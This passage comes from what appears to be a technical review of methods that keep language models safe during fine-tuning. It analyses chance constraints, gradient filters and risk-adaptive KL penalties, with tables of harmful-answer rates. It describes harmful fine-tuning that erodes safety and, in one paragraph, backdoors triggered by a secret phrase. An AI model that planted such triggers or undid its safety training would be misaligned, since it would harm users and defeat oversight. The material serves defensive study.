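All three papers measure reward and stability. None tracks a separate cost or puts a confidence bound on one, so the experiments don't show whether a policy that trains stably also stays within a risk budget.

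### What accepted responses establish

TRM's theorem requires a limit that holds over every reachable context, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking doesn't establish this. Masking removes only responses that exceed the limit, and if any response exceeds it, the theorem's condition is false and the bound doesn't apply.

They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70% as a diagnostic. This may help spot unstable training, but a single rejected response shows that the condition is violated. Even if 1,000 independent responses all pass, up to 0.3% of responses could still contain a token over the threshold, at 95% confidence.

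Operators who only want to limit a violation rate do not need the maximum. For each response written by the old policy, let W be the product of its token ratios. The expected value of max(0, 1 − W) equals the TV between the two response distributions. Because max(0, 1 − W) lies between 0 and 1 for responses of any length, Hoeffding's inequality applies if the operators fixed the new policy before drawing the responses.

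If the average is 0.5 percentage points over 10,000 independent responses and η = 0.025, the TV is at most 1.9 points. The new policy then stays within the 5% budget as long as the old policy's violation rate is at most 3.1%. This calculation requires only the two models' probabilities, so nobody has to judge the new responses for harm. However, it helps only after small updates, because the TV could easily be close to 1 at the divergences that these training experiments allow.

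### A chance constraint on safety examples

Fine-tuning a model to imitate example answers can weaken its safety, even without reinforcement learning. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) try to prevent this with a chance constraint in *Beyond Average Safety*. They start from a reference model and a fixed set of safety examples, each a prompt with an acceptable answer. During fine-tuning, at most 5% of these answers may lose more than 0.1 in log-probability. A loss of 0.1 makes an answer about 10% less likely.

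This 5% is not a violation rate. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the model's probability lies on other answers, and the constraint doesn't limit how many of those are harmful.

Counting the answers over the threshold gives no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never below the count. With their settings, the ramp equals ten times the loss in log-probability, or zero if the answer has become more likely. Keeping the ramp's average below 5% therefore means keeping the average loss below 0.005, with gains counted as zero. Despite the paper's title, this is a limit on an average, though it is stricter than a limit on the ordinary average because improvements on some examples can't offset losses on others.

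A gradient filter enforces the limit. Let g be the ramp's average minus 5%, so that a negative g means there is slack. Before each update, the filter predicts how fast the fine-tuning step would raise g. If the rise is no faster than the slack allows, the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the filter subtracts just enough of g's gradient to satisfy

rate of change of g ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant. The experiments set κ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, one step may then use all the remaining slack but no more, and a model over the limit has to return to it in one step. CPO's linear cost constraint works similarly, but CPO also limits the KL.

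The guarantee that g never becomes positive holds for exact gradients and continuous changes. The experiments estimate g from batches of ten safety examples. If 5% of examples are over the threshold, 60% of these batches contain no examples over it. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer for this noise but do not derive its size from a confidence bound. The optimizer, AdamW, also rescales the step for each parameter, which the derivation doesn't cover.

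For the main experiments, they first trained three models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each on film-review sentiment, news topics or school mathematics, with harmful answers making up half of the 1,000 training examples. A classifier judged the models' answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The results for mathematics are averages over three seeds:

| Model | Harmful answers before safety training; after it | Harmful answers after plain fine-tuning; with the filter | Mathematics accuracy after plain fine-tuning; with the filter |
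|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43%; 35% | 64%; 36% | 63%; 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43%; 55% | 68%; 55% | 30%; 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55%; 79% | 89%; 79% | 36%; 27% |

The filter kept the share of harmful answers close to that of the reference model, including on the other two tasks, where accuracy was at least 90%. In mathematics, it reduced the smallest model's accuracy by more than half. For that model, raising the harmful share of the sentiment data from 5% to 50% increased harmful answers from 43% to 55% under plain fine-tuning, but only from 31% to 34% with the filter.

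The reference models were far over a 5% budget, and the initial safety training had made two of the three worse by this measure. The method preserves whatever safety the reference has. It offers no finite-sample guarantee for new prompts, only measured results. Entesari and Fazlyab list the fixed safety dataset as a limitation and suggest scoring the model's own answers instead.

### A KL penalty that depends on risk

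Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the strength of a KL penalty to the apparent risk of the training data. Their loss is

(1 − β) × imitation loss + β × KL(new‖reference),

where β rises with a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes either from another language model that judges answers, or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it writes anything. Harmless data get a small β, so the model can learn from them freely.

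Goel and colleagues describe this as a soft trust region that depends on the data. The penalty discourages large changes but does not prevent them. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1%, and training repeatedly uses that answer as the target. The loss is then lowest when the probability has risen to about 3.2% with β = 0.9, or about 18% with β = 0.5. If the risk score misses a harmful example, β stays small and the model can move even further from the reference model.

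The measured protection is strong. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples, then measured how often harmful prompts succeeded:

| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
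| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

A fixed constraint gave most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning, and adapting the penalty added less. Adapting the penalty helped more against a backdoor, in which training teaches a model to give harmful answers only after a secret phrase. With the phrase present, attacks on the two Qwen models succeeded 13% and 18% of the time under the adaptive penalty, compared with 46% and 44% under the fixed constraint. Without the phrase, the same two models gave harmful answers 12% to 13% of the time, compared with roughly 3% after plain fine-tuning.

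Goel and colleagues also analyse, under simplified assumptions, how errors in the risk score affect the method, but they give no finite-sample bound on harmful answers. Even if the evaluation had used 300 independent new prompts, an exact 95% binomial upper limit below 5% would allow at most eight successful attacks (2.7%), and only Phi-3.5-mini's measured rate is below that.

The results of the two fine-tuning methods are not comparable because the papers use different prompts and scoring methods. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the prompts in Entesari and Fazlyab's evaluation but only 0.3% in Goel and colleagues'. A 5% budget would therefore be unattainable under the first measure and easy to meet under the second.
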